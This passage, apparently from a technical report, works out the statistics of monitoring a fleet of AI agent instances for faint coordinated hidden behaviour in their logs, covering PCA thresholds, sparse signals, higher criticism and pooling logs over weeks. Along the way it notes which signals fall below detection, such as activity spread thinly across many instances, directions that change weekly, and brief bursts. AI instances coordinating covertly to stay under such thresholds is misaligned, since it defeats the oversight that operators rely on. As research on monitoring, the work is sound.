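The squared-length test can mistake underestimated noise for a signal. With 13,400 instances, the signal raises the squared length from 1,000 to 1,134, but so would noise with a variance 13% higher than the operator assumed. *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2022) gives a test that avoids this problem. It divides the sample into two batches, averages each one, and takes the inner product of the averages. In pure noise the inner product has mean zero whatever the noise variance, and a common shift raises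 that mean to a². By the three-standard-error rule, this test needs about 19,000 instances in total, which seems a small increase. Both tests need the baseline mean. If the operator has to estimate it from an earlier period with as many instances as the current one, the squared-length test needs about 26,800 instances in each period.

Centring, which deletes a shift common to all instances, also weakens one that only some of them share. When all the participants shift the same way and the others don't shift, the variance that remains after centring is

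θ = ε(1 − ε)a².

For small ε this is close to εa², so whether the sign varies hardly matters. It peaks at a²/4 when ε = ½ and falls to zero at ε = 1.

The operator could subtract the baseline mean instead of the current one. *Separation of the largest eigenvalues in eigenanalysis of genotype data* (2013) similarly uses uncentred data to count the subpopulations in a genetic sample. A shift common to all instances would then survive as a spike of strength a², but detecting it would still take 10 million instances. The sample covariance matrix is built from products of features, which stay the same when a log vector changes sign, so it does not capture the agreement in sign across instances. A monitor needs to test averages as well as covariances, and the test on averages is far more sensitive when it applies.

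The guess at the direction can be rough. If its angle to v has cosine c, the signal's amplitude along the guess is ca. A guess that is 60 degrees off halves the amplitude. When the sign varies, this raises the requirement from 180,000 to 2.9 million, still less than a third of what PCA needs. An operator might get such a guess from an earlier incident, or from test instances prompted to show the behaviour.

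### When only some instances take part

Halving the participation fraction quadruples the number of instances needed. The next table gives the smallest detectable amplitude *a* for fleets that record 1,000 features per instance. The smallest fleet has about as many agents as the group METR investigated in 2026.

| Instances | All take part | 10% take part | 1% take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.96 | 3.0 | 9.6 |
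| 10,000 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.0 |

With 100,000 instances and 1% participation, a² must exceed 10. A shift of that size would not show in a single log. The squared length of an ordinary log vector averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45, and the signal raises the average to 1,010. A typical participant's log vector would be longer than about 59% of the others.

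Someone who knew v would find the same participants easily, since each one is 3.2 standard deviations from the centre along that direction. A list of every instance more than three standard deviations out would contain about 560 of the 1,000 participants and 270 of the 99,000 others. At the threshold, however, PCA gives no information about v, and the shift of 3.2 is only 0.1 per feature when spread over all 1,000 features.

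It may seem odd to apply a theorem about random scores to a fleet where 99% of the scores are zero. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2012), in *The Singular Values and Vectors of Low Rank Perturbations*, provide better grounds for doing so. They treat the signal as a fixed matrix of low rank added to the noise, and for Gaussian noise the threshold depends only on the singular values of that fixed matrix. (The singular values of a matrix X are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀX.) It makes no difference which instances take part. With k participants the signal matrix has a single non-zero singular value, a√k, and the condition for an outlier becomes

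ka² > √(np).

This agrees with the earlier formula and makes it easier to see that, for a fixed number of participants k, detection gets harder as non-participating instances are added to the analysis and n grows. The 1,000 participants above are just at the threshold in a pool of 100,000. If the operator can narrow the pool to 25,000 instances that include all 1,000, the required a² falls from 10 to 5. A random quarter of the fleet would contain only about 250 of them, and the required a² would rise to 20.

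If participants are likely to share a customer, a task or a start time, it can be useful to test each such group of instances separately. The operator must then lower the false-alarm rate of each test to account for the number of tests.

Under this condition, a group is also harder to detect if it spreads its activity thinly across more participants. Suppose the participants need a fixed total shift ka to achieve some effect. Then ka² equals (ka)²/k, so with ten times as many participants each doing a tenth as much, the left-hand side falls to a tenth.

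Participants may also form several groups with unrelated patterns of behaviour. *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016) gives the threshold for data points divided among several clusters. With g clusters, the squared separation needed for an outlier is g − 1 times as large as with two, because the signal's variance is split among g − 1 directions. For a given separation, the number of instances needed grows as (g − 1)², so six groups would need 25 times as many instances as two.

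### One feature over many time windows

The columns of the data matrix can also be successive time windows for a single feature, such as the number of messages an instance sends per minute. Suppose we observe N instances over T windows, and the participants follow a shared time course, rising and falling together or exactly opposite. Let b be the typical size of the shift in one window, measured in noise standard deviations, and let the time course have an average square of 1.

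If all N instances take part, the signal matrix has the singular value b√(NT). In these units the threshold that Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derived is (NT)^(1/4), so an outlier appears when

b > (NT)^(−1/4).

With N = T = 10,000, which is roughly a week of one-minute windows, the threshold is 0.01. At that threshold, the shift in one instance adds up over the whole week to one noise standard deviation along the time course, which is too little to notice in one log even for someone who knew exactly what to look for.

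If only k instances take part, the condition is b > (N/T)^(1/4)/√k. When N = T, the threshold is 1/√k, so 100 participants among 10,000 instances would need a shift above 0.1 per window, and 1,000 participants would need one above about 0.03.

At twice the threshold with every instance taking part (b = 0.02), Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formulas give a squared overlap of 0.75 for each of the two singular vectors. One vector estimates the time course and the other estimates each instance's share in it. The operator can compare the estimated time course with the times of software updates, outages and news events before anyone reads a transcript.

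Centring each instance on its own average over the week preserves a shared time course, but subtracting the fleet's average in each window removes any course that all instances follow with the same sign, along with harmless rhythms such as the working day. To detect a same-sign course, the operator should test the fleet average itself, which by the three-standard-error rule would detect b = 0.002 in this example. This test only works if the operator has a good model of the ordinary rhythms.

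Shorter windows give more columns but do not necessarily help. Suppose the signal changes slowly and the noise in different windows is independent. Cutting each window in half halves both the signal and the variance of the noise, which reduces b by 29%. It also doubles T, but that lowers the threshold by only 16%, so the slow signal becomes harder to detect. The windows should be about as long as the signal's fluctuations.

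### Useless features and very wide tables

The same trade-off applies to ordinary features. A feature that the signal doesn't affect increases p but not a². An operator who needed 10 million instances with 1,000 features would need 40 million after adding 3,000 such features.

Adding a feature that the signal does affect reduces the required n only if the signal shifts that feature enough. The required n is proportional to p/a⁴, so adding one feature with a squared shift of δ² reduces it when δ² is more than a²/(2p), which is half the average squared shift of the features already in the table. The operator can't check this in advance without knowing v, but the rule is a reason not to record every available feature and rely on PCA to pick out the useful ones.

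Jin, Ke and Wang (2015), in *Phase Transitions for High Dimensional Clustering and Related Problems*, study the model with varying signs, in which each row is a fixed vector multiplied by plus or minus one, with Gaussian noise added. They use a general theorem on comparing experiments to show that replacing some columns with pure noise makes sorting the rows harder for any method. One of their methods discards columns that vary little before running PCA, which helps when the signal is concentrated in a few columns.

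Text embeddings and detailed counts could easily give a table far more features than instances. The original theorems let n and p grow in proportion, so it was not obvious that they would apply to such tables. Feldman (2021), in *Spiked Singular Values and Vectors under Extreme Aspect Ratios*, proved that the threshold for a² remains √(p/n) as the table becomes ever wider or ever taller. Seo (2026), in *Asymptotics of ultra-high-dimensional generalized spiked sample covariance matrix*, finds a critical spike size of the same order for very wide tables with an uneven baseline.

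Extreme tables differ in what the operator recovers. Feldman shows that the singular vector on the longer side becomes uncorrelated with the true signal, but the one on the shorter side can remain accurate. With 1,000 instances and a million features, the threshold for a² is 31.6. At twice that level, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formulas give a squared overlap of 0.74 for the instances but only 0.04 for the features. The operator could identify many of the participants but learn almost nothing about what they had in common. Jin and colleagues similarly find a range of signal strengths where sorting the rows is possible even though screening the columns one by one can't pick out the useful features.

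The reverse holds in a very tall table, such as the example with 10 million instances and 1,000 features. There we could estimate the direction of a signal well above the threshold quite accurately. But each instance moves only 0.1 standard deviations along that direction, so our guess about which way any one instance moved would be little better than chance.

### Faint splits in human populations

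Population genetics has relied on this threshold for two decades. In *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis*, Patterson, Price and Reich (2006) asked how much data it takes to detect that a sample of people comes from two slightly different populations. Their table has a row for each person and a column for each genetic marker, and each entry is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2). They subtract the column means, rescale the columns and test the largest eigenvalue against the Tracy–Widom distribution.

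Geneticists measure the difference between two populations by F_ST, roughly the share of genetic variation that lies between them and not within them. Patterson and colleagues applied the result of Baik and colleagues, which was then still a conjecture for real data in some respects, to two groups of equal size. They found that the split becomes detectable when

F_ST > 1/√(people × markers).

This is the same law as in the arrangement by time windows, with F_ST in place of b². Extra markers help here, unlike the useless features above, because the populations differ slightly at markers throughout the genome and each new marker adds some signal. The formula also applies to a fleet whose signal affects every feature about equally. With 2,000 instances and 500 features, the table has a million entries, and the shift per feature must exceed the fourth root of one millionth, or about 0.03 noise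 standard deviations, to be detectable. Detecting a shift half as large takes 16 times as many entries.

To test the prediction, Patterson and colleagues simulated tables of about a million entries, using 32, 64, 128 or 256 people and adjusting the number of markers to match. The predicted threshold was an F_ST of 1/1,024 in every case. They varied F_ST from 1/8,192 to 1/128. The test found nothing significant below the threshold and usually gave overwhelming significance above it. Above the threshold, tables with more people and fewer markers gave stronger evidence for the same number of entries. For a fleet, the balance between instances and features matters little for whether a signal is detectable, but once it is, extra instances strengthen the evidence more than extra features do.

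They also compared their method with STRUCTURE, a widely used program that sorts people into populations by fitting an explicit genetic model. With 100 people and 1,600 markers, the threshold is 0.0025. Below it, neither method had a reasonable chance of success. Near it, the results varied, and above it, both methods nearly always succeeded. This fits the theoretical finding that the limit also applies to methods other than PCA.

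For 1,000 people and 100,000 markers, the threshold is an F_ST of 0.0001. Northern and southern Europeans typically differ by about 0.006, which is 60 times the threshold. Patterson and colleagues predicted that most large human datasets would show detectable structure.

In simulations of an unstructured population, 1,000 at each of two table sizes, the largest eigenvalue closely followed the Tracy–Widom distribution. Genotypes are far from Gaussian, so this result is encouraging for logs made up of small counts. However, genotype entries can't exceed 2, while some log features have no upper limit. Neighbouring markers are also correlated, and Patterson and colleagues allow for this by estimating an effective number of markers from the eigenvalues.

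Sensitivity also produced false leads. In one medical study, an unexplained axis of variation turned out to match the laboratory plates that held the samples. In an African dataset, another axis came from related individuals the researchers should have removed. Both patterns were real, but neither reflected the population structure the researchers were looking for.

A later paper, *A spectral theory for Wright’s inbreeding coefficients and related quantities* (François and Gain, 2021), sets a much stricter minimum F_ST of about (1/√L + 1/√n)² for n rows and L markers. With 1,000 rows and 100,000 markers this is 0.0012, twelve times Patterson's value. It is higher because François and Gain require the variance between the populations, taken alone, to exceed the largest eigenvalue of the noise. This is stricter than detection requires, since a signal can produce an outlier while its own variance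 is still inside the bulk. François and Gain need it mainly so that the leading eigenvalues give an accurate estimate of F_ST.

Their simulations show how the lower threshold can mislead. They generated 200 datasets from a single unstructured population, with 100 individuals and about 10,000 markers, and split each sample into two groups by the sign of the first principal component. The average F_ST between these artificial groups was about 1.1%, well above Patterson's threshold of 0.1% for a table of that size. The stricter criterion correctly rejected every split. An operator who split instances along the top eigenvector and then measured the difference between the two groups would make the same mistake, finding a difference far above the threshold in a fleet with no hidden signal.

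## Detection near and below the threshold

In a very large fleet, a shared signal below √γ does not make an alarm on the top eigenvalue more likely to go off. Nadakuditi and Edelman, among others, concluded that reliable detection is impossible there. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, called this reading "overly pessimistic". They showed that a test using all the eigenvalues beats chance, though only by very little for most signals below the threshold.

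### Contiguity and the limit on power

Below the threshold, the distributions of the eigenvalues with and without the signal are contiguous. This means that if an event's probability goes to zero under one distribution as the fleet grows with γ fixed, it also goes to zero under the other. If a test's false-alarm rate goes to zero, its probability of detecting the signal therefore does too, so no test can drive both false alarms and misses to zero.

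Contiguity does not show how small the errors can be. *Finite Size Corrections and Likelihood Ratio Fluctuations in the Spiked Wigner Model* (2017) makes this point about a related model and distinguishes strong detection, where both error rates vanish, from weak detection, where some error is inevitable.

Onatski and colleagues worked out the best possible weak detection. In the limit, all the evidence in the eigenvalues about a signal of given strength is worth a single draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 without the signal and d with it. If the operator doesn't know the exact noise level,

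d = √(−½ [ln(1 − θ²/γ) + θ²/γ]),

and the highest power at a false-alarm rate α is

1 − Φ[Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − d],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the operator does know the noise level, the second θ²/γ drops out of d.

The table applies these formulas at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The last column covers John's test (1971), which measures how spread out the eigenvalues are. A test on the top eigenvalue would have 5% in every row.

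| θ as a share of √γ | Best test, noise level unknown | Best test, noise level known | John's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.6% | 10.3% | 6.4% |
| 0.7 | 9.0% | 14.4% | 8.1% |
| 0.9 | 16.0% | 23.2% | 10.7% |
| 0.95 | 21.2% | 28.6% | 11.6% |
| 0.99 | 33.2% | 40.3% | 12.4% |

The formula derived by Onatski and colleagues implies that a signal below the threshold can be detected with high probability only if it is extremely close to the threshold. When the noise level is unknown, the best test reaches 50% power only when θ is within 0.1% of the threshold, and 80% only within about one part in a million. They call detection with high probability "quite possible" below the threshold, especially close to it, and later say that the signals detectable with high probability are concentrated near the threshold. At half the threshold, an alarm is only 1.3 times as likely with the signal as without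 it, so it would hardly justify reading any transcripts.

*Signal Detection in High Dimension* (Onatski, Moreira and Hallin, 2018) showed that the limit holds for every test that treats all directions alike, whether or not it uses eigenvalues. The limit does not apply to tests that exploit structure in the signal, such as a small number of affected features. The paper also extends the limit to several signals, each along its own direction. With k signals of equal strength, d is k times as large, so five signals at half the threshold raise the best power from 6.6% to about 17%.

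### Where the remaining evidence sits

The best test for a given θ compares how probable the observed eigenvalues are with the signal and without it. When the noise level is known, the logarithm of this likelihood ratio is approximately

−½ [Σₖ ln(z₀ − λₖ) − C] + ½ ln(1 − θ²/γ), with z₀ = (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ).

Here λₖ are the sample eigenvalues, and C is the value the sum would have if the eigenvalues followed the Marchenko–Pastur density exactly. The point z₀ comes from applying the formula for an outlier's position to a signal too weak to produce an outlier. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.2, z₀ is 1.8, just above the bulk edge at 1.73.

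The sum measures how far all the eigenvalues lie from that point, and the signal moves them slightly towards it. In a fleet with 500 features, the sum falls by about 0.51, or 0.001 per eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of a noise matrix repel one another and keep a nearly regular spacing, so the sum has a standard deviation of only about 1, however many features there are. If the eigenvalues scattered independently, the random variation in the sum would be much larger than the shift caused by the signal.

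In practice the operator doesn't know θ, so the test uses the largest likelihood ratio over a range of θ values. In simulations by Onatski and colleagues, this test's power came close to the limit. They recommend calculating the exact ratio and simulating the alarm level, because the approximation breaks down whenever the top eigenvalue exceeds z₀.

Knowing the noise level helps because the signal adds θ to the total variance of the features, but this increase is hard to use because it is so small. In a fleet of 5,000 instances and 500 features, a signal at nine tenths of the threshold raises the total from 500 to 500.28, and underestimating the noise level by 0.06% would look the same. Onatski and colleagues rightly treat the unknown noise level as the more practical case.

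Dividing the eigenvalues by their average corrects an error in the overall noise level, but not differences in variance between features. John's test calculates the variance of the eigenvalues after this division. In the same fleet, noise alone gives about 0.1002, with a standard deviation of 0.0004, and the signal adds 0.00016. If the features' true variances differ by a standard deviation of 1.3%, those differences add as much as the signal does.

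Suppose the operator scales each feature by its standard deviation in an earlier period with 5,000 instances. Sampling error alone puts each variance estimate off by about 2%. This raises the false-alarm rate of John's test from 5% to about 26%, roughly twice its power against any signal below the threshold. The false-alarm rate of a test on the top eigenvalue rises only to about 7%. For real logs, that robustness probably matters more than the few points of power gained by testing the whole spectrum.

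Dobriban (2016), in *Sharp detection in PCA under correlations*, also warns that tests built for equal, uncorrelated features may fail to control the false-alarm rate. Dobriban instead chooses the best function of all the eigenvalues for a given uneven baseline. In simulations, this method had a lot of power below the threshold when the baseline eigenvalues were widely spread. However, it requires the baseline eigenvalues, which an operator would usually have to estimate.

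Estimating the baseline covariance raises the detection threshold. Johnstone and Onatski (2015), in *Testing in high-dimensional spiked models*, cover the case where the whole baseline covariance is estimated from a second sample that contains only noise. If both samples have 5,000 instances and 500 features, their formula gives a threshold of 0.60, compared with 0.32 for a known baseline. They also find that power rises faster below this higher threshold when the second sample is not much larger than the number of features, so a test on all the eigenvalues is more useful in that case.

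### The blurred threshold in a real fleet

The power limit describes a signal at a fixed distance from the threshold in an ever larger table. In a real fleet, the change from undetectable to detectable is gradual. Bloemendal and Virág (2011), in *Limits of spiked random matrices I*, proved how the top eigenvalue of real data behaves in this critical window, as Baik and colleagues had conjectured. The distribution there depends on

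w = (1 − θ/√γ) / (1/√n + 1/√p)^(2/3).

As w goes from large positive to large negative values, the distribution changes from Tracy–Widom to the Gaussian scatter of an outlier, with a different distribution at each value in between.

With 5,000 instances and 500 features, the denominator is 0.15, so a signal 15% below the threshold has w = 1. If n and p grow together, the window narrows slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/3). Adding instances alone hardly narrows it, because with 500 features and unlimited instances the denominator would still be 0.13. The power limit exceeds 50% within 0.1% of the threshold, but that range is deep inside the window, where the formula behind the limit no longer applies.

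*How weak are weak factors?* (Bykhovskaya, Gorin and Sodin, 2025) tabulates the distributions in the window by simulation and adds corrections for data tables of moderate size. Interpolating between the tabulated values gives the approximate power of the top-eigenvalue test in this fleet at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| θ as a share of √γ | θ | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 4% |
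| 1 | 0.32 | 9% |
| 1.2 | 0.38 | 38% |
| 1.5 | 0.47 | 96% |

In an infinite fleet, the power would jump from 1% to 100% at the threshold. In this fleet, the signal has to be about 50% above the threshold before the monitor becomes dependable. Just below the threshold, the top eigenvalue has slightly more power than the limit theorem suggests. At nine tenths of the threshold, its power is 4%, while the limit formula gives 4.7% for the best possible test, so switching to a likelihood-ratio test may gain very little in a fleet of this size.

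After an alarm, we can use the same distributions to judge how strong the signal might be. The usual confidence interval assumes Gaussian scatter, and near the threshold it can become far too wide or misleadingly narrow. Bykhovskaya and colleagues instead construct an interval from every signal strength θ for which the observed eigenvalue would not be unusually high or low. These intervals are valid for weak, critical and strong signals.

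A reading of 1.747 in the fleet of 5,000 is exactly at the 1% alarm level. At that reading, the best single estimate of θ was 0.39, with a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 0.48. The interval excludes zero, which is evidence of a signal, but it includes the threshold of 0.32, so the signal may be too weak for the reported direction to be informative.

The difference also matters in real data. Bykhovskaya and colleagues examined the growth of 117 American industrial sectors over 139 quarters and found four eigenvalues above the bulk edge of 3.68. For the smallest, 3.75, one Gaussian interval for the signal strength ran from 0.93 to 1.99. All of it was above the threshold of 0.92, so the eigenvalue would have counted as an informative signal. Their own interval ran from 0 to 2.02, so the eigenvalue could have been noise, and they kept only the other three. A standard factor-counting method, which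 assumes strong signals, found only one or two, depending on the version.

Computing these intervals also requires the noise level, which is estimated from the middle half of the eigenvalues because a few signals barely affect them. The estimate's error is small compared with the width of the intervals, provided the bulk has the Marchenko–Pastur shape.

### Pooling weeks of logs

Collecting more rows improves detection of a faint signal more than refining the test does. If the signal keeps the same direction from week to week, an operator can stack M weekly tables into one, which lowers the threshold from √(p/n) to √(p/(Mn)).

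*Stacked SVD or SVD stacked?* (Baharav, Nicol and colleagues, 2025) compares stacking with running PCA on each dataset and averaging the resulting directions. In one example, every dataset has a signal exactly at its own threshold. The separate directions are then uninformative, so averaging them doesn't help. Stacking all M datasets gives a squared overlap of 1 − 2/(M + 1) with the true direction, which is 0.6 for four datasets.

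This example uses the same fleet of 5,000 instances and 500 features, with independent rows and a signal of θ = 0.2 that lasts six weeks. In any single week's data, the signal is at 63% of the threshold. The table shows the approximate power of a single top-eigenvalue test on the pooled logs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Weeks pooled | Rows | Threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.316 | 1.5% |
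| 2 | 10,000 | 0.224 | 4% |
| 3 | 15,000 | 0.183 | 19% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 0.158 | 63% |
| 5 | 25,000 | 0.141 | 94% |
| 6 | 30,000 | 0.129 | over 99% |

Six separate weekly tests, with their alarm levels raised to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, would detect this signal only about 2% of the time. Adding up the weekly log likelihood ratios would work better, but by the formula for an unknown noise level, even the best combination of the six sets of eigenvalues would detect it only about 4% of the time. The stacked table preserves the evidence that the same faint pattern recurred, which the weekly eigenvalues lose because they don't record direction.

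Pooling loses much of its advantage if the signal's direction changes. If the direction turned by 60 degrees after three weeks, the largest extra variance in the pooled data would fall from 0.2 to 0.15, and the power after six weeks would drop to about a third. If the signal moved each week to a new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, its pooled strength would be θ/M. That falls faster than the threshold, so pooling would make detection harder.

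Pooling with quiet weeks also dilutes the signal. A one-week burst with θ = 0.5 would nearly always trigger that week's alarm, but averaged with two quiet weeks, its strength would fall to 0.17, below the three-week threshold of 0.18. The operator should therefore keep running the weekly test alongside the pooled one. Each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm, which sequential alarms are designed to take into account.

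Baharav and colleagues show that weighting the datasets by their signal strength avoids dilution. With the best weights, the pooled signal is detectable when the sum of θ²/γ over the weeks exceeds 1, so including weeks with little signal doesn't make detection harder. But the weights depend on each week's θ, which an operator can't reliably estimate from a week below its own threshold. The operator could instead use outside information, such as the date of a model update, to choose which weeks to pool.

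## Signals with structure: better tests and their limits

Pooling more logs lowers the detection threshold, √γ. An operator can also detect weaker signals by using partial knowledge of the signal or the noise. No test reliably detects signals below √γ when their direction could be anything, but better tests exist when the signal affects only a few features, when the noise has a known non-Gaussian shape, or when the signal appears in two kinds of log at once.

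### Signals in a few features

Suppose a hidden behaviour affects only k of the p features and shifts each by the same amount, up or down. This structure doesn't help PCA detect the behaviour, because with Gaussian noise the eigenvalues depend on the signal's strength, not its direction.

Exhaustive search does gain. It lists every direction that has exactly k non-zero entries of equal size, measures the variance of the logs along each one, and takes the largest. Perry and colleagues prove that in large tables such a search reliably detects the signal when

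ln M < (n/2) · [θ − ln(1 + θ)],

where M is the number of directions on the list. Each direction gives noise one more chance to look like a signal. PCA in effect searches every direction there is, so a short enough list leaves noise fewer chances.

Diagonal thresholding is much faster. It runs PCA on only the features with unusually high variance. Each affected feature has extra variance θ/k, which must be well above the sampling error of √(2/n).

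The table compares the signal strength θ that the three methods need in a fleet of 100,000 instances with 10,000 features each (γ = 0.1). The entry for diagonal thresholding is the strength at which a typical affected feature reaches a 1% alarm level, corrected for testing 10,000 features.

| Affected features | PCA | Diagonal thresholding | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
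| 100 | 0.32 | 2.1 | 0.17 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 6.4 | 0.27 |

Checking features one at a time beats PCA when ten features are affected, but is nearly seven times worse when 100 are. Exhaustive search does best in every row, but it is infeasible because it would have to check about 10³⁶ directions for ten features and 10²⁷¹ for 100.

Covariance thresholding, which Krauthgamer, Nadler and Vilenchik proposed, uses pairs of features. It sets every small entry of the sample covariance matrix to zero and computes the top eigenvector of what remains. With ten affected features and θ = 0.15, less than half of what PCA needs, each affected pair has a covariance of 0.015, which is 4.7 standard errors. A cut-off at four standard errors keeps about 35 of the 45 covariances among the affected features and about 3,200 of the 50 million noise covariances. The noise covariances are scattered over the whole matrix,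 but those among the affected features sit together in one small block, which produces a large eigenvalue.

With 100 affected features and θ = 0.2, each covariance is only 0.6 standard errors, so any cut-off that removes the noise also removes the signal. According to *Sparse PCA* (2024), covariance thresholding works below the BBP threshold when far fewer than √n features are affected, but researchers believe that no efficient method works below it when far more than √n are affected. An efficient, or polynomial-time, method is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (2026) still calls covariance thresholding the best known efficient algorithm.

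Covariance thresholding also depends on the noise being equally strong in all features and uncorrelated between them. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (2026) constructs an uneven baseline covariance for which the method fails. Even with as many samples as it normally needs, it returns a direction at right angles to the true one at least half the time.

Sparsity stops helping once the signal affects too many features. In the example, with 500 affected features, the guarantee for exhaustive search is 0.34, slightly worse than PCA. Perry and colleagues report that when instances far outnumber features, no method, however slow, can recover the signal below PCA's threshold unless the signal affects less than about 9% of the features.

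### The computational gap

For signals that affect 100 features, exhaustive search would detect them down to θ = 0.17, while the known efficient methods detect them only down to roughly 0.3. To match exhaustive search on 100,000 instances, PCA would need 360,000, or 3.6 times as many.

Berthet and Rigollet studied this gap in *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (2012). They compared the exhaustive statistic with others that a computer can calculate quickly by convex optimization, and their guarantees for the quick ones required a stronger signal. They then linked improving the quick methods to the planted-clique problem, a well-known problem about graphs, and *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013) is about that link.

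In the planted-clique problem, someone draws a random graph on m points by tossing a coin for each possible edge, and may then connect every pair of points in one small group to form a clique. The task is to decide whether a clique was added. Exhaustive search succeeds once the group has more than about 2 log₂ m points, which is 27 when m is 10,000. Known efficient methods need a group on the order of √m points, or 100 in this example, and decades of work have not closed the gap.

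A set of k affected features resembles a clique, because every pair in the set is correlated while other pairs are not. The proofs use a fast procedure that turns a graph into a data table and a clique in the graph into a sparse signal in the table. An efficient test for sparse signals close to the statistical limit would therefore find small cliques efficiently. *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components* (2014) extends the argument from detecting the signal to estimating its direction, and needs a weaker assumption, that no efficient algorithm can identify the whole clique.

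This evidence is conditional, since nobody has proved that the planted-clique problem is hard for all efficient algorithms. Separate evidence comes from studying low-degree algorithms, a large class that compute simple polynomials of the table's entries. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models* (Li, 2025) summarizes results showing that these algorithms also fail below the BBP threshold, under mild assumptions about the signal. Those results apply to signals that touch a fixed fraction of the features, however small, so they do not contradict the success of thresholding when the signal touches ten features out of 10,000.

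Perry and colleagues found signs of another gap that does not involve sparsity. Suppose a hidden rule makes instances vary less than normal along a direction in which every feature has equal weight, positive or negative. If the rule removes 99% of the variance, the smallest eigenvalue reveals the rule only when γ is below 0.98. Exhaustive search over the possible signs works up to γ = 2.6, where features far outnumber instances, but no efficient method is known to work that far.

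### A few participants

The same reasoning applies if we exchange rows and columns. If k of the n instances carry the signal in an unknown direction, an exhaustive search would try every group of k instances, add their log vectors with every combination of plus and minus signs, and look for an unusually long sum.

In a fleet of 100,000 instances with 1,000 features, this search would detect 100 participants if their squared shift a² were about 31, while PCA would need 100. Screening the logs one at a time by their length, the counterpart of diagonal thresholding, needs about 250 regardless of the number of participants. With only ten participants, PCA needs 1,000, so screening is more sensitive.

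Detection is far easier if the operator knows, perhaps from an earlier incident, which features the signal shifts and in which direction. The operator can then combine those features into one score per instance, scaled so that ordinary instances' scores follow a standard normal distribution. Participants' scores follow a normal distribution with mean a. When there are very few participants, the fleet's average score hardly moves, so the test has to use the upper tail of the scores.

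Donoho and Jin proposed a test for this case in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004). For each cut-off t, let N(t) be the number of instances that score above t, and let q(t) be the probability that noise alone exceeds t. The higher-criticism statistic is the largest value, over all cut-offs, of

[N(t) − n·q(t)] / √(n·q(t)(1 − q(t))).

This measures, in standard deviations, how far the number of high scores exceeds the number expected from noise alone. The operator does not have to decide in advance whether to look for a few very high scores or many moderately high ones.

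*Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) gives the exact limit for large fleets. Write the share of participants as n^(−β), with β between ½ and 1, and their shift as a = √(2r ln n). Detection is possible when β is below

- ½ + r, if r ≤ ¼
- 1 − (1 − √r)², if ¼ < r ≤ 1.

Higher criticism reaches the detection limit and does not require β (how rare participants are) or r (how strong their signal is) as inputs. For 100 participants among 100,000 instances, β is 0.6 and the limit is a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. For ten participants, the limit is 2.7 standard deviations.

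These limits are optimistic for a real fleet. With 100 participants and a shift of 1.5, the excess of high scores is less than one standard deviation at every cut-off. But with a shift of 3, about 16 participants score above 4, compared with only about three instances from noise alone, and the test would easily detect the excess. Comparing averages would miss it, since the fleet's average rises by only 0.003, about one standard error. PCA, which isn't given the direction, would need a shift of 10.

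The test is reliable only if the operator models the tail accurately. If ordinary instances exceeded 4 about six times as often as the normal distribution predicts, they would produce the same excess. Participants may also vary more or less than other instances. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reports that Cai and colleagues found this difference in variance has "a surprising phase-change effect" on whether detection is possible.

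### Noise with a known shape

PCA's threshold is the same for Gaussian noise and for most other noise with the same variance. This makes alarms easier to set, but it also means that PCA leaves useful information unused. Perry and colleagues prove this limitation for the Wigner model, in which the data are a symmetric table of pairwise measurements, such as a similarity score for every pair of instances. The model adds a signal λxxᵀ to independent noise, scaled so that PCA detects the signal when λ exceeds 1. The spiked covariance model approaches the Wigner model as γ goes to zero.

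As an extreme example, suppose that, apart from scaling, each noise entry is exactly +1 or −1. In a large table, the signal changes each entry by a far smaller amount. PCA doesn't use the fact that the noise takes only two values, so it misses a weak signal just as it would under any other noise of variance 1. But an entry of 1.003 must be noise of 1 plus a signal of 0.003. Subtracting the nearer of +1 and −1 from each entry therefore recovers the signal exactly, however weak it is.

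For noise with a smooth density p(w), the best transformation replaces each entry w by

f(w) = −p′(w)/p(w).

The operator then runs PCA on the transformed table. This lowers the threshold from 1 to 1/√F, where F is the noise's Fisher information, the average of f(w)² over the noise. For Gaussian noise, f(w) = w, so the transformation changes nothing and F = 1. All other smooth noise of the same variance has a larger F, so Gaussian noise is the hardest case.

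The gain depends on the shape of the noise distribution. For the logistic distribution, which resembles the normal but has slightly heavier tails, F is 1.10 and the threshold falls only to 0.95. If the noise clusters around two values with a standard deviation of 0.3 around each, F is about 11 and the threshold falls to about 0.3. In a two-cluster example from Perry and colleagues, with a table of 1,200 rows and a signal of λ = 0.9, an outlier eigenvalue is visible only after the transformation.

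The theorem assumes independent entries whose noise density is smooth and known. An operator would have to estimate that density from logs known to be free of the signal. Errors in the estimate matter most where the density is low, because f divides by the density. Similarity scores also violate the independence assumption, since all scores involving the same instance depend on that instance's log.

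The trick with exact values also fails for counts, even though counts are also discrete. A hidden behaviour that makes an instance slightly more likely to call a tool changes how often the count is 5 or 6, but never shifts a count from 5 to 5.003.

### Two kinds of log

Many operators record several kinds of data about each instance, such as the text of its messages and the timing of its tool calls. If a hidden behaviour affects both, the operator can look for it in three ways:

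- Separate PCA analyses each table on its own.
- Joint PCA places the two tables side by side, so that each instance has one longer log vector.
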